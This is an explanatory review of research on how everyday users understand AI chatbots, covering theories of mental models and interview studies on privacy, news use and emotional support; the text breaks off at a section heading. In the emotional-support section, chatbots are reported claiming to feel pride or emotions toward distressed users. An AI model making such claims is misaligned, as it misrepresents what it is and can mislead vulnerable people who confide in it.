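# How everyday users understand AI chatbots, and how that understanding forms and changes through use

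## What a mental model is, and why a chatbot invites several

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are programs that reply to messages in ordinary language. Each one runs on a large language model (LLM), a system that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Most people who use chatbots have never studied how they work, but they still have beliefs about what kind of thing a chatbot is, where its answers come from, and what it will do next. These beliefs influence whether someone checks an answer, what private details they type in, and what they conclude when an answer turns out to be false.

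Research on these beliefs is recent. In March 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, Datta and Dickerson (2023) wrote in *Who's Thinking?* that they knew of no study of how the general public understood any LLM. The concepts researchers now use are decades older. Psychologists and communication scholars developed them in studies of pocket calculators, desktop computers and, later, voice assistants, and it is not always clear how far they apply to chatbots.

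### Mental models and folk theories

A mental model is a person's internal picture of how a system works, which they use to predict and explain what it does. Datta and Dickerson give the example of the button at a pedestrian crossing, which people press because they believe it makes the walk signal come sooner. In many cities the button does nothing, so a mental model can guide behaviour even when it is wrong.

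The standard account comes from the cognitive scientist Donald Norman. His *Some Observations on Mental Models* (1983) separates four things that are easy to confuse: the target system itself, *t*; a conceptual model of it, C(*t*), which engineers or teachers invent to describe the system accurately and completely; the user's mental model, M(*t*); and the researcher's description of that mental model, C(M(*t*)). A published finding that "users think ChatGPT is a search engine" belongs to the last kind. A researcher has reconstructed it from what people said or did, and the reconstruction can be wrong even when the quotations are accurate.

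Norman watched people solve arithmetic problems on hand-held calculators while they thought aloud, and questioned them afterwards. They cleared the calculator before every problem and tended to press the key several times, although only one of the three types needed clearing. Some users thought the later presses cleared additional registers, while another pressed ENTER twice and called it a superstition. Norman did not think them foolish, because a single habit that works on every calculator takes less effort than remembering which one needs what. He concluded that mental models are incomplete and fade when unused, that people can barely "run" them in their heads, that people mix up their models of similar devices, and that they will do extra physical work to avoid extra thinking. On this view, a mental model can be inaccurate as long as it is good enough to get a workable result.

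Two of Norman's points apply directly to chatbots. The first is that people mix up their models of similar devices, and a chatbot and a search engine both present an empty text box. The second, which he called observability, is that the parts of a mental model should correspond to things the user can see. A calculator has few parts and a visible display, but a chatbot shows a finished reply and very little of what went into it, so many different explanations of how it works can fit what the user sees.

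A folk theory is an informal, often partial explanation of a technology that users share and act on, whether or not it is correct. The term comes from psychology and anthropology, where Susan Gelman and Christine Legare reviewed it in the 2011 article *Concepts and Folk Theories*. In Annual Reviews' *An Interview with Susan A. Gelman* (2012), Gelman gives the example of an inborn tendency to assume that members of a category share a hidden essence. This tendency helps people learn categories but misleads them badly when they apply it to race or gender. Social media researchers later adopted the term because users could not see the algorithm ranking their feeds and explained to one another why a friend's posts had vanished.

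In principle, a mental model is held by one person and a folk theory is shared among people, but the literature does not keep them separate. In *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, a proposal for a workshop on this problem, Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027) complain that authors use the two terms interchangeably. Other terms are also in use. In-Mind's *How humans form beliefs about conversational AI* uses "Theory of Machine" for people's beliefs about how intelligent systems work and what they might do next. Two studies that use the same label may have measured different things, so it helps to check what the participants were doing when the researchers took the measurement.

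### How researchers find out what people believe

Nobody can inspect M(*t*) directly. Sanchez and colleagues sort the available methods into four families, and each has a characteristic way of going wrong.

Interviews and open-ended questions let people use their own words, but people use whatever words are convenient. In *8bit-GPT* (2025), participants talked to a chatbot running on an obsolete Macintosh, and one of them was willing to use human terms for simplicity while "keeping the understanding that it is fundamentally just math". So when someone says in an interview that a chatbot "thinks", that is weak evidence that they believe it does.

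In a second family of methods, the participant leads, either by thinking aloud while using the system or by "teach-back", explaining the system as if to another person. Drawing and card sorting suit people who lack the vocabulary to describe the system, and metaphors collected in surveys ("it's like a librarian") serve a similar purpose. The researcher has to interpret what participants produce, and a drawing of a brain inside a computer can mean several things.

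The remaining family consists of structured judgments. Some are rating scales, such as survey measures of mental capacity attribution, which is how far people believe a system can do things like remember, intend or feel. Researchers can use scales to compare thousands of people, but the questions may introduce ideas that respondents had never considered. Prediction tests, in which participants see what a system did and then guess what it will do next, are closer to what Norman had in mind. Researchers can use many such guesses to estimate a human generalization function, the rule by which people use one answer they have seen to predict how the system will handle another question.

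Many experiments also record behaviour, especially reliance, which means acting on a chatbot's answer. Researchers usually measure reliance by how often a person's final answer matches the chatbot's. Although this is easy to count, it is hard to interpret, because a person in a hurry may accept an answer they doubt.

### How a chatbot produces a reply

To call a user's belief mistaken, we need a C(*t*) to compare it with. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) provides a compact one, which the account below mostly follows.

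The process starts long before any user arrives. In pretraining, the developer feeds the model enormous amounts of text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the model returns a probability for every token that could come next. The developer then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so as to lower the average of

−log p(actual next token | the tokens before it).

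The penalty is about 0.7 (using natural logarithms) if the model gave the actual next token a probability of 0.5, and about 4.6 if it gave that token 0.01. Adjusting the weights to reduce this penalty over a vast corpus moves them towards a compressed and lossy approximation of how text tends to continue, not a table of stored sentences. Once training ends, the weights do not change while people use the product.

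After pretraining, a model continues text, and a likely continuation of a question may be another question. So the developer trains it further. One method trains the model on curated pairs of instructions and good responses. Another, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), turns people's preferences between replies into a reward signal. Both methods change the same weights that hold what the model learned in pretraining. The helpful first-person assistant that users meet comes largely from this further training.

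When a user sends a message, the product gives the model a longer text, the context, which typically opens with hidden instructions from the company (the system prompt) and includes the conversation so far. The model returns probabilities for the next token, a selection rule picks one, the product adds it to the context, and the cycle repeats until the reply is complete. The selection rule often involves some chance, so the same question can get different answers. This basic cycle does not include checking the reply against the world, and the same process produces both correct replies and hallucinations, which are false or meaningless output presented as ordinary answers.

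Many chatbot products give the model tools. The model can then write a command, such as a search query, and the surrounding software runs it and adds the result to the context before the model continues.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot when their local library closes on Saturdays, and the product does not run a search. The model produces a plausible time, perhaps because libraries often close around then or because its training data included an old timetable. The user then asks it to check the library's website. This time the software fetches the page and adds its text, including the opening hours, to the model's context before the model replies. The two replies may look much the same on the screen, but the belief that the chatbot "looks things up" is wrong for the first and only partly right for the second, because the model still generates its answer token by token and can misstate what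 the page says.

Such additions make a large difference. On FreshQA, a test of up-to-date factual knowledge, adding retrieved text improved GPT-4's accuracy by 32.6 to 49.0 percent over the same model without it, according to figures Lin collects. On a set of genomics questions, an older OpenAI model connected to a public database scored 0.83, while models without tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. These models are old, but the point is about how the systems are built, and it has become more relevant as companies attach more tools.

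Lin distinguishes three kinds of chatbot memory: information in the weights, information in the current context, and information that the product stores outside the model and inserts when it seems relevant. If a chatbot "remembers" in June that a user mentioned being vegetarian in March, it is almost certainly using the third kind, and the model itself has not learned anything about the user. But companies may reuse conversation logs to train later models, so the belief that "it learns from my chats" could become true of a later version.

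This standard is more definite about where the text comes from than about what, if anything, counts as understanding. Lin states that these systems lack human-like understanding, unified beliefs and consciousness, but grants them "functional understanding", roughly the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks. That position is reasonable, but it is philosophical and disputed. A user who believes the weights change during a chat has made a checkable mistake, but whether a user is wrong to believe the chatbot understood a question depends on what they mean by "understood".

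### Experts have folk theories too

Lin argues that experts can hold folk theories too, because "folk" describes a way of explaining, regardless of how sophisticated the speaker is. Some of the best-known slogans about LLMs came from researchers and serious writers, who meant something limited by them. "Stochastic parrots" was shorthand for a wide critique of scale, data sources and the harms of human-like text, and "a blurry JPEG of the Web" was an analogy about compression. These slogans became folk theories when people detached them from those arguments and reused them as complete accounts of what an LLM is.

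Lin's taxonomy lists six misconceptions, and each takes something true and stretches it.

| The claim | What is true in it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| LLMs are just autocomplete | Pretraining does consist of next-token prediction | Further training and tools change what the finished system can do |
| LLMs are the average of the internet | Pretraining fits the common patterns in a huge body of text | The model learns a whole distribution, and bland replies usually reflect the company's settings |
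| LLMs just memorize their training data | Models do reproduce some passages word for word | Most output recombines patterns from many sources |
| LLMs remember everything about me, or nothing | Weights stay fixed in use, and products may keep separate records | Weights, context and outside storage work differently |
| Safety training is a removable filter on a neutral core | Companies do add separate filters | Fine-tuning and RLHF rewrite the weights themselves |
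| LLMs think like humans, or understand nothing | Models do many tasks well without a human-like mind | Competence at a task and being an agent are separate questions |

Two of the six are pairs of opposite beliefs. Someone who stops believing that a chatbot remembers everything can come to believe that it remembers nothing, which is no more accurate.

As evidence that institutions reason this way, Lin cites the AI policies that the publisher SAGE and two psychology associations had in force in April 2026. The Association for Psychological Science warns that LLMs can produce content that is "linguistically but not scientifically plausible". Lin reads this as treating language and science as opposites and ignoring systems that retrieve and check sources. Lin also finds a "lookup-table" view of LLMs in SAGE's warning that a model may reproduce chunks of existing text. These readings are possible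 but not very charitable, since both warnings are true of plenty of chatbot output, and a short warning in an author guideline is weak evidence of what its writers believe. Lin's taxonomy is a diagnosis of a debate and does not measure how many experts hold any of the six views.

A correct description of how a chatbot works can still mislead. "It only predicts the next word" is accurate about the mechanism, but a person who concludes from it that a chatbot cannot look up today's news would be wrong about many current products.

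### Three pictures

Studies of chatbot users report their findings under dozens of headings. To compare those findings, this report sorts them roughly under the three labels below, which do not come as a set from any single study. The labels describe beliefs, so more than one can apply to the same person.

Users can picture a chatbot as a machine that looks up or calculates its answers, a program that follows rules or scripts its makers wrote, or a communicator that takes part in the conversation and means, wants or intends something.

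The differences between these pictures are clearest when something goes wrong. Suppose a chatbot recommends a book that does not exist. A user with the machine picture is puzzled, because a lookup should return a real book or nothing, and may wonder whether the database has a bad entry or the question was badly worded. A user with the program picture suspects that the makers told the chatbot always to give an answer, or that it has a bug the next update will fix. A user with the communicator picture thinks the chatbot bluffed or wanted to please, and may ask it why it lied and take its apology as a promise to do better.

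None of these pictures matches the account above, in which the title was simply a probable run of tokens, but each has some basis. The machine picture fits the moments when a product really does search or run a calculation. The program picture was right about older systems, which followed rules their designers had set, as In-Mind points out, and it still fits system prompts and filters. It is only partly right about the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which Lin discusses. The model's official app has filters that interrupt or overwrite replies on politically sensitive topics, so a user who suspects a rule there is correct. But some of the censorship is in the model's weights as a result of training, and no one wrote that part as a rule. The communicator picture fits chatbots' outward behavior rather well, since developers train models to reply in the first person and to take account of what the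 user has said.

Research on voice assistants from before ChatGPT suggests that people don't consistently see them as either things or persons. In *Voice-Based Agents as Personified Things*, Etzrodt and Engesser (2021) asked people to place Alexa or the Google Assistant on a scale between thing and person, in one survey of 853 students at a German university in late 2018 and another of 435 people. Some chose "thing" outright, but most chose something in between, a thing with some attributes of a person. The student survey had a response rate of 2.6 percent, so its exact shares are unreliable, but the second sample showed the same tendency. Etzrodt and Engesser also describe earlier interviews by the communication scholar Andrea Guzman, in which people talking about Siri kept switching between "she" and "it". Guzman's explanation was that people saw Siri as a thing again when their attention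 moved from the voice to the program. If that is right, a study that asks for a single classification records only how people see the assistant at that moment.

### Theories of when each picture appears

Four bodies of theory predict which mental model of a chatbot people will adopt. All of them predate modern chatbots, and they differ in what counts as evidence, which explains some of the apparent disagreements between later studies.

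**Computers as social actors.** In the 1990s Clifford Nass and colleagues at Stanford argued that people apply social rules to computers automatically. Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, reviewed experiments in which participants applied gender stereotypes to computers, returned favours to them and were polite to them. The participants did this "mindlessly", even though they knew that a computer does not warrant politeness. Nass and Moon therefore rejected anthropomorphism as an explanation for these reflexive responses, since they used the term to mean a belief that something non-human has human traits such as feelings or intentions.

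In the best-known experiment, from 1994, a computer taught each participant a series of facts, gave a test, and then praised its own teaching. Participants then rated the computer's performance, either on that same computer or on an identical one in another room. People tend to rate a teacher more kindly in person, and participants apparently did the same with the computer. Ratings averaged 5.6 on the same machine and 4.5 on the other one, with ten participants in each group.

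Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the procedure in the Netherlands in 2022 with 132 participants. Both groups gave an average of 5.7. Heyselaar suggests that the effect may hold only for technology that is still new, as computers that behaved at all socially were in the early 1990s. If so, it will eventually disappear for chatbots too. The null result is convincing within its limits, and it is strong evidence against the original claim that all people respond this way regardless of experience. The novelty explanation is more speculative because the study tested one old technology in one year, and Heyselaar allows that participants may have assumed the two computers shared data over the internet, in which case they could have been polite to both.

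Papers differ on whether the effect holds for chatbots. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs*, from August 2026, predicts that it will, because chatbots are still emerging and give far richer social cues than a 1994 desktop. *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* draws on recent extensions of the theory to suggest that people who use such systems a lot may develop separate habits for dealing with media and stop applying the ones they use with humans.

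The theory is useful here mainly as a warning about method. It is about how people behave, so evidence for it would be that people treat a chatbot differently when only a social cue changes, preferably people who would deny that the chatbot has feelings. Someone who types "thank you" may be fully convinced that the chatbot is a machine, and if that person said so in an interview, it would not refute the theory.

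**Source orientation** refers to whom people take to be speaking when a computer addresses them. Sundar and Nass (2000), in *Source orientation in human-computer interaction*, concluded that people respond to the computer itself as the source. If they were responding to the programmer behind it, politeness to a computer would be ordinary politeness to an absent human. The study gave everyone an identical interaction but told some participants that they were dealing with a computer and others that they were dealing with its programmers. If people thought of the programmer anyway, this description would have made no difference, but it did make one. It also made a difference in a second version, which replaced the programmer with an imagined person on a network.

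Guzman asked the same question about voice assistants in interviews published in 2019. Users again treated the technology as the source, but some heard the voice *of* the phone, while others heard an assistant *in* the phone, separate from the device. Responding to a machine as a source does not mean mistaking it for a person. For *Ontological Boundaries Between Humans and Computers and the Implications for Human-Machine Communication*, Guzman interviewed 73 US adults about voice assistants and automated writing software and found that they differentiated between humans and computers.

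This theory is most relevant to the program picture. A user who responds to an odd reply with "they've told it to say that" is treating the people behind the machine as the source. Sundar and Nass's result suggests that people don't start out thinking this way, although their participants used software from before 2000. A chatbot also has more possible sources than that software did: the model, the company, the people who wrote the training text, and the web page it has just retrieved. A modern test would vary which of these the interface mentions and measure whether users' expectations change.

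The **machine heuristic** is the mental shortcut of assuming that something done by a machine is probably done well. In an early experiment, readers rated identical online news stories higher in quality when they believed a computer, rather than news editors, had selected them. *Machine heuristic* (2024) developed a seven-item scale for this belief from three surveys with 1,129 participants in total. Six groups of descriptions contributed to it: expert, efficient, rigid, superfluous, fair and complex. Two or three of these are unflattering, so the shortcut is more specific than general enthusiasm for technology.

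The theory predicts that the machine picture appears when something on the screen reminds people that they are dealing with a machine, and that it appears most strongly in people who already hold the belief. The clearest evidence would therefore be that believers respond more than non-believers to a machine but no differently to a human, and one experiment on disclosing personal information found this pattern. People learned to expect precision from calculators and databases, but a chatbot generates probable text, so the expectation fits it only when it uses such tools. If the theory is right, a chatty interface should weaken the machine picture and could make people more careful about facts, even though a chatty style is not itself a sign of inaccuracy.

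**The three-factor theory of anthropomorphism.** The fullest explanation of the communicator picture comes from the psychologists Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, who proposed in 2007 that people anthropomorphize more under three conditions.

The first is that knowledge about humans comes easily to mind and seems to apply. A face or a voice can be enough to trigger it, according to the account of the theory in Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me*. Fluent conversation is presumably a stronger trigger. Reinecke, Ting and colleagues (2025), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Anthropomorphism in LLMs*, collect evidence that people link conversation with agency from very early in life. In one study, infants of 12 to 13 months watched an adult talk to a box covered in brown fur, which beeped back in turn. When the box then rotated, the infants followed its "gaze", as they do with people but not with inanimate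 objects. Expectation also matters. In a virtual forest with no one in it, participants who believed they had a 95 percent chance of meeting another being "detected" one more often than those who believed the chance was 5 percent. Reinecke and colleagues argue that both findings extend to chatbots, but neither experiment involved one.

The next condition is a wish to predict and control one's surroundings, which psychologists call effectance motivation. *Making Meaning by Seeing Human* describes it as a major determinant of anthropomorphism, since people attribute a mind to something when they need to make sense of it. The last condition is a lack of social connection. Pradhan, Findlater and Lazar (2019) saw signs of this among older adults with smart speakers, where lonelier people tended to personify the speakers more.

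Unlike the work of Nass and colleagues, this theory holds that anthropomorphism varies between people and situations, so survey answers do count as evidence. The theory would be weakened if lonely users and users who badly want to understand the system attributed no more mind to a chatbot than anyone else.

The point about prediction and control also applies to failures. Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues (2010), in *Making sense by making sentient*, reported that unpredictability increases anthropomorphism. A chatbot is unpredictable when it gives two different answers to the same question or breaks down in a bizarre way. On this account, a bad error could make users more inclined, rather than less, to think the chatbot has a mind. A user who can't explain the error by thinking of the chatbot as a machine might explain it by attributing a mind to it.

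## Interviews and focus groups: what users say a chatbot is

The theories above predict when people will adopt a particular view of chatbots. To learn what those views are, researchers have mostly asked users to explain them. The samples are small, often about twenty people, but participants give reasons for their answers.

In *Into the black box*, Li, Kim and Lou (2026) analysed focus groups in which laypeople discussed how chatbots such as ChatGPT work. The participants' beliefs fell into three areas: where a chatbot's knowledge comes from and how it produces a reply, what the chatbot is like, and what users expect of it. A belief in one area does not determine beliefs in the others. For example, someone can be sure that a chatbot is neutral and have no idea where its answers come from.

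### Where the answers come from

The clearest evidence on how people think a chatbot produces a reply comes from *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2024), which is based on video interviews with 19 people in July and August 2023. Eighteen used ChatGPT and one used Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot at the time. The study was about privacy, so participants brought at least three of their own conversations to discuss, then drew a diagram of what the chatbot does with their input, explaining it as they drew. The interviewer showed them how such systems work only after they had finished drawing.

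Eight participants described what the researchers call a "super searcher". In this view, the chatbot breaks a question into keywords, looks them up on the live internet or in a database copied from it, and combines what it finds. This is almost identical to the machine picture, though some participants added parts of the program picture. One imagined rules that match keywords to databases, and the Bing Chat user assumed that humans contributed to the replies.

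Whether the super searchers were wrong depends on the product they used. Seven of the eight used GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, which could not search the web that summer. The eighth used Bing Chat, which could. A user who describes a current chatbot the same way will often be right that it searched the web, but the description still leaves out the step in which the model writes the reply token by token.

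Six participants described something close to that step. They said a single trained model produces one word after another, with some randomness, from the user's message and the words so far. Zhang and colleagues call this view the "stochastic parrot", and it doesn't fit any of the three pictures. All six had technical backgrounds, but so did three of the other 13 participants, one of them a super searcher and two who could say very little about the process.

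Those two belonged to a group of four whose view of ChatGPT the researchers labelled "magic". In their drawings, a message goes to an LLM or a database and a reply comes back, with nothing in between. One of the four used the word "magic", and another called the system a black box and said she had never thought about it before. These drawings are compatible with all three pictures, so they don't show that these people held any particular belief. In Norman's terms, the interviewer asked for M(*t*) when these users had hardly any M(*t*) to report, so the drawing may have been the first model each of them had made.

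People can have a mental model of a chatbot without being able to use it. In *Understanding Mental Models of Generative Conversational Search*, Degachi, Kernan Freire and colleagues (2025) watched 16 regular users think aloud while carrying out four search tasks. The researchers had built the chatbots, using a GPT-4 model from January 2024 that retrieved web pages before answering. Most participants' mental models were too abstract to explain why a particular search turned out as it did. Some participants pictured the source of the answers as a mass of loose text and as a structured database at the same time. They had these difficulties even though they came from the researchers' own network, most of those who gave details worked or studied in design or computer science, and they rated their own technical knowledge at 8.1 out of 10 on average.

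Degachi and colleagues also varied how much information the interface showed. The simplest version showed only the reply, and the most detailed added the sources, the system's search query, and a yes-or-no statement of whether the answer appeared in those sources. The extra information made the system easier to interpret only for people whose mental models were already fairly complete, and it lowered satisfaction. A list of sources presumably doesn't help much if the user doesn't know what the system does with them.

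*Action, Ease & Personalization* (Barchas-Lichtenstein, Mishra and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI), draws on interviews with weekly chatbot users who follow the news through chatbots. CNTI interviewed 27 people in the United States and 26 in India, each of whom spent an hour sharing their screen and talking through what they did (CNTI, *About This Study*). Many treated the presence of links as proof that an answer was accurate and rarely opened them. One American saw no need to check because "you can always double check if you want to".

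Two beliefs seem to support this habit. The first is the machine picture again, as when an Indian interviewee described chatbots as "nothing but a library" that picks up information people have stored. The second draws on the communicator picture. In CNTI's *Where Information Comes From*, some interviewees assumed that a chatbot had "read" and "understood" the pages it linked to, so its answer would reflect them accurately. The researchers thought that some interviewees used these words only as a shortcut. But a person who doesn't open an article because the chatbot "read" it is acting as if the word were literally true.

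### What happens to what users type

Participants in the 2023 interviews also described what they thought the company does with their messages. Eight saw user input as a quality indicator. They thought the system used a person's messages to judge which replies were good, and favoured similar replies in future. Some thought that a message also served as an index entry, so that the next person with a similar question would get the stored answer with the best rating. One participant also pictured human reviewers who label old replies as good or bad and decide which to reuse.

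The idea that a user's input counts only as a rating is a reasonable guess, since it resembles RLHF, the training method that uses people's preferences between replies. But it leaves out that the text of a message can also become training material, and that a later model may reproduce parts of it. One participant who held this view could not see how the zip code in her prompt could affect anyone else's reply. Zhang and colleagues point out that people who think this way find it hard to imagine that their input could leak.

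Ten participants thought of their input as training data that could shape later replies. Eight of them assumed it would improve one model shared by everybody, while two believed each user had a personal model. One of the two had noticed that ChatGPT's answers got much better over the course of a conversation and concluded that it was adapting to her. She was probably right that the answers improved, since a longer conversation gives the model more context. But the model's weights stay the same, and she couldn't tell from the screen whether the improvement came from added context or from training.

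The other was reluctant to share her account because she thought other people's messages would spoil the training of her model. She also worried that ChatGPT might use her short stories as inspiration for strangers. These worries conflict, since a model that was hers alone could not pass her stories to strangers, but she may never have had a reason to compare them.

Four of the 18 ChatGPT users already knew that it had a setting to keep their conversations out of training, and all four held the training-data view. A more accurate understanding of ChatGPT may lead people to find the privacy controls, but people could equally learn from the setting that conversations are used for training.

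The question becomes harder when a chatbot passes information to other services. In *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 21 US adults, aged 18 to 62, to go through the steps of booking a New York hotel with both ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, using invented personal details. Gemini searched through Google's own service, Google Hotels, while ChatGPT used an add-on from the travel company Expedia. After each task, participants drew where they thought their data had gone. Google renamed its chatbot from Bard to Gemini in February 2024, during the study.

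The drawings of Gemini followed four patterns, which differ in the role the chatbot plays.

| Model | Where the data goes | People who held it for Gemini | Of these, people with privacy concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key Player | User, chatbot, parent company | 4 | 4 |
| Medium | User, chatbot, parent company, plugin | 4 | 4 |
| Representation | User, chatbot and company as one, sometimes a plugin | 4 | 4 |
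| Agent | User, chatbot, plugin | 9 | 8 |

In the Key Player model, Gemini itself collects the details and completes the booking, and trust in Google does not carry over to it. One man thought Google had stricter rules for personal data than its chatbot did. In the Medium model, Gemini is only an interface to Google, which does the work. People with the Representation model regarded Gemini and Google as the same thing, so their opinion of the company applied to the chatbot too. One would not give Gemini his payment details because of Google's record on privacy. These differences show source orientation in a new setting, since some people take Gemini's request for a credit card number to come from Google and others take it to come from Gemini. In the Agent model, Google plays no part, and the chatbot passes the request straight to the booking service.

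For ChatGPT, all 21 people drew the Agent model, and only five of them had privacy concerns. For Gemini, 20 did. Wang and colleagues point out that this reverses the usual finding in privacy research, where people trust a company's own services more than those of outsiders. They attribute the difference to what was on the screen, since most participants didn't know how either system worked and looked for clues. ChatGPT displayed the Expedia icon, so people could tell their request was going to a service they knew. Gemini displayed a Google Hotels icon, but most people didn't notice it or took it for part of Google. With fewer clues, they made more varied guesses about Gemini and worried more.

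The explanation plausibly accounts for the variety of the drawings, but I doubt that it accounts for the trust. Nine participants drew the simple Agent model for Gemini as well, and eight of them still worried about it. Six of the eight worried about Gemini but not ChatGPT, although they had drawn the same path for both, so something other than the model's simplicity must have made the difference. It could have been Expedia's reputation, or Google's. It could also have been the booking process, since ChatGPT left the user to finish on Expedia's site, while Gemini appeared to complete the booking within the chat. The study cannot separate these possibilities because it always paired ChatGPT with Expedia and Gemini with Google Hotels. The researchers acknowledge that the reputations of the chatbots' parent companies influenced participants' models, and that they did not test how a plugin's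 own reputation might matter.

The more reassuring model was no more accurate. Wang and colleagues regard all four models as incomplete or inaccurate. The Agent drawings of ChatGPT left out OpenAI, the company that runs it and receives whatever users type.

### A machine that feels like a friend

So far, people have mostly described chatbots as equipment, but people who confide in chatbots describe them differently. In *Generative Confidants*, Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine (2026) recruited adults who used a general-purpose chatbot for emotional support at least once a week. Participants kept a diary of these conversations for two weeks, with the option to upload the conversations, and then gave an interview. The 24 who finished were mostly young and living in UK cities. They used their usual chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, so the results aren't specific to one model.

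In 22 of the 24 interviews, the researchers found what they call an "artificial human" mental model, which combines human-like and machine-like qualities. Participants described a convincing illusion of talking to a person, with a personality that varied between products. One said that ChatGPT trying to be casual was like "your dad trying to use Gen Z slang". Participants also described a system that processes huge amounts of information ("Google but times 100"), seems objective, and has no body, feelings or life history.

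In one interview, a participant with the pseudonym Syrl described the chatbot as a friend, maybe a best friend, while also calling it a thing with no face, body or real emotions. Syrl also said that it does not understand what people tell it, either in meaning or in feeling, and that this was "a bit difficult to face".

The two statements are compatible because one is about what the system is and the other is about what it is like to talk to it. Several participants described this difference themselves. One called the conversations a kind of role play, and another spoke of suspending belief. Unlike the people in Nass and Moon's account, who were polite to computers without noticing, the chatbot users noticed their social response, thought it factually unwarranted, and carried on because it helped.

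For many of them, believing that the chatbot was a machine also made it easier to treat as a friend. Seventeen of the 24 valued it partly because confiding in it felt safer than confiding in a person. One said that it has no thoughts or feelings and so "can't form opinions about you". A human friend might be hurt or shocked, or repeat what they had heard. This reason for confiding in a chatbot holds only if the machine picture or the program picture is true, since a real communicator could judge the user.

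However, Volpato and colleagues found that in eight participants' conversations, the chatbot claimed to be present or to have feelings. One told a participant called Syrl that it was proud of them, and another told Leigh that it felt something "in my bones". The researchers suspect that this warm, personal style discourages people from remembering that they are talking to a machine. Their evidence that it changes what people believe is thin, because the same people could describe the machine well when an interviewer asked. They may still have thought less about it being a machine during a distressing conversation.

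The category of "artificial human" fits 22 of the 24 participants, including both Syrl, who denied that the chatbot understood anything, and Xiam, who felt as though certain versions of Claude really cared about people. Xiam comes close to believing that the chatbot is a communicator, while Syrl mainly experiences it as one. Because the category is so broad, it doesn't help much in predicting, for example, which participants would be hurt by a cold reply.

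The same combination appears in studies that were not designed to look for it. The Bing Chat user from 2023, who thought of the chatbot as a searcher with some human help, had told it about his late brother. He said of the chatbot, "He wanted to know everything." If the researchers had asked him only for a diagram, they would have concluded that he simply saw the chatbot as a machine.

### Three routes to a belief

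Li and colleagues identify three ways people form their folk theories: interpreting terms they have heard, drawing conclusions from using the chatbot, and comparing it with familiar objects. The other interviews contain examples of each and show how each can mislead.

Li, Kim and Lou use the term "machine learning" as their example. People learn all the time, so users may naturally suppose that a machine that learns is learning from their current conversation. In the technical sense, the learning is over before the conversation starts. "Training" has the same problem. Leigh, in the emotional support study, liked a chatbot "because I have trained it to respond how I want". Leigh had given it instructions and feedback, and may have meant only that. But a listener who took the word literally would get the idea of a personal model, an idea that two of the 2023 participants already had.

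Conclusions that users draw from direct use start from something that happened, and they can be right. A programmer in the 2023 interviews typed a classmate's name into a coding assistant, and it filled in the classmate's school ID number. He became wary of what ChatGPT might remember, and unlike most participants, he raised the subject before the interviewer did. The woman who inferred a personal model from improving answers reasoned similarly but was wrong. Both users saw only the output, which several mechanisms could have produced. The Expedia icon also gave users incomplete evidence, since they could correctly see that Expedia was involved but had no reason to think about OpenAI.

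An analogy supplies a whole set of expectations at once. Comparing a chatbot to a library, for example, suggests that its contents exist somewhere and that someone selected them. *Do we trust ChatGPT as much as Google Search and Wikipedia?* describes a focus group and interviews in which researchers asked 14 people to make such comparisons. It reports that trust depended mainly on whether people thought someone controlled what gets in (perceived gatekeeping) and on how complete the information seemed. Some participants trusted ChatGPT less than Google Search and Wikipedia. An analogy can therefore make people more careful if they use it to notice what a chatbot lacks.

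People take similar routes to understanding image generators. Di Lodovico, Torrielli and colleagues (2025), in *How Do People Develop Folk Theories of Generative AI Text-to-Image Models?*, interviewed 20 people about Stable Diffusion, which produces pictures from written descriptions, and asked them to explain its output. Some built a theory from the pictures, while others started with a theory and used it to explain the pictures. This roughly matches the difference between learning from use and starting from a term or an analogy. Participants developed theories that seem specific to image generators, but they also attributed various "mental states" to the model. Fluent conversation may encourage people to see a mind in a system, but this study suggests they can also see one in a system that doesn't converse, at least when asked to explain a strange picture.

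### From belief to prompt

Li and colleagues conclude that folk theories shape the strategies people use with chatbots. This is clearest when a strategy would make no sense without the belief behind it.

Some of the news readers in the CNTI interviews told the chatbot to use only "verified" or "evidence-based" references, or to give "proof-based answers". This request makes sense to someone who thinks of a chatbot as a library, and in a product that searches, it may change which pages the software retrieves. But the strategy assumes that the answer will agree with the pages, as CNTI notes. An instruction to be accurate cannot guarantee that. One American wondered what percentage of an answer came from Fox News and what percentage from CNN, and wanted the chatbot to draw on them equally. This request assumes that an answer is a blend with measurable shares, which is a poor description of token-by-token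 generation.

Beliefs about training affect what people withhold from a chatbot. The programmer who had seen the school ID number used ChatGPT to proofread an unpublished paper, but pasted in no more than a few sentences at a time so that it could not remember the whole paper. This probably did not protect him, because the company could store all the pieces, but it was consistent with his theory. The woman with the short stories hesitated to ask for feedback on them. Someone who thinks that messages are used only as ratings would not think to take either precaution.

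In the emotional support study, 17 of the 24 participants described learning to shape the chatbot's replies by rewriting their instructions, giving star ratings, or asking it to memorise a change. Xiam reported feeling unseen in one diary entry, blamed the prompt and changed it, and felt more seen in the next. Most participants thought that the user should lead the conversation, and one described the chatbot as a tool that responds to commands. Seeing the chatbot as a program let Xiam treat a disappointing reply as a problem with the prompt, whereas few people would blame their own phrasing if a human friend's reply felt cold.

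Volpato and colleagues also grouped participants by how they wrote. Some sent one or two short messages, as they would to a search engine. Others chatted in many short messages, and a third group sent fewer but much longer ones, as if writing in a journal. The journal writers tended to be more aware of how much the result depended on their own effort. This fits the idea that people's beliefs about chatbots guide how they prompt, but people may also learn how much the answer depends on their effort by writing out a problem at length.

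Inferring users' beliefs from their behaviour is even riskier. One participant in the 2023 interviews pasted only parts of her résumé into ChatGPT because, she told the interviewer, the document was long and she was too lazy to select all of it. In a conversation log, the omission would look like caution about personal data.

### What twenty people can establish

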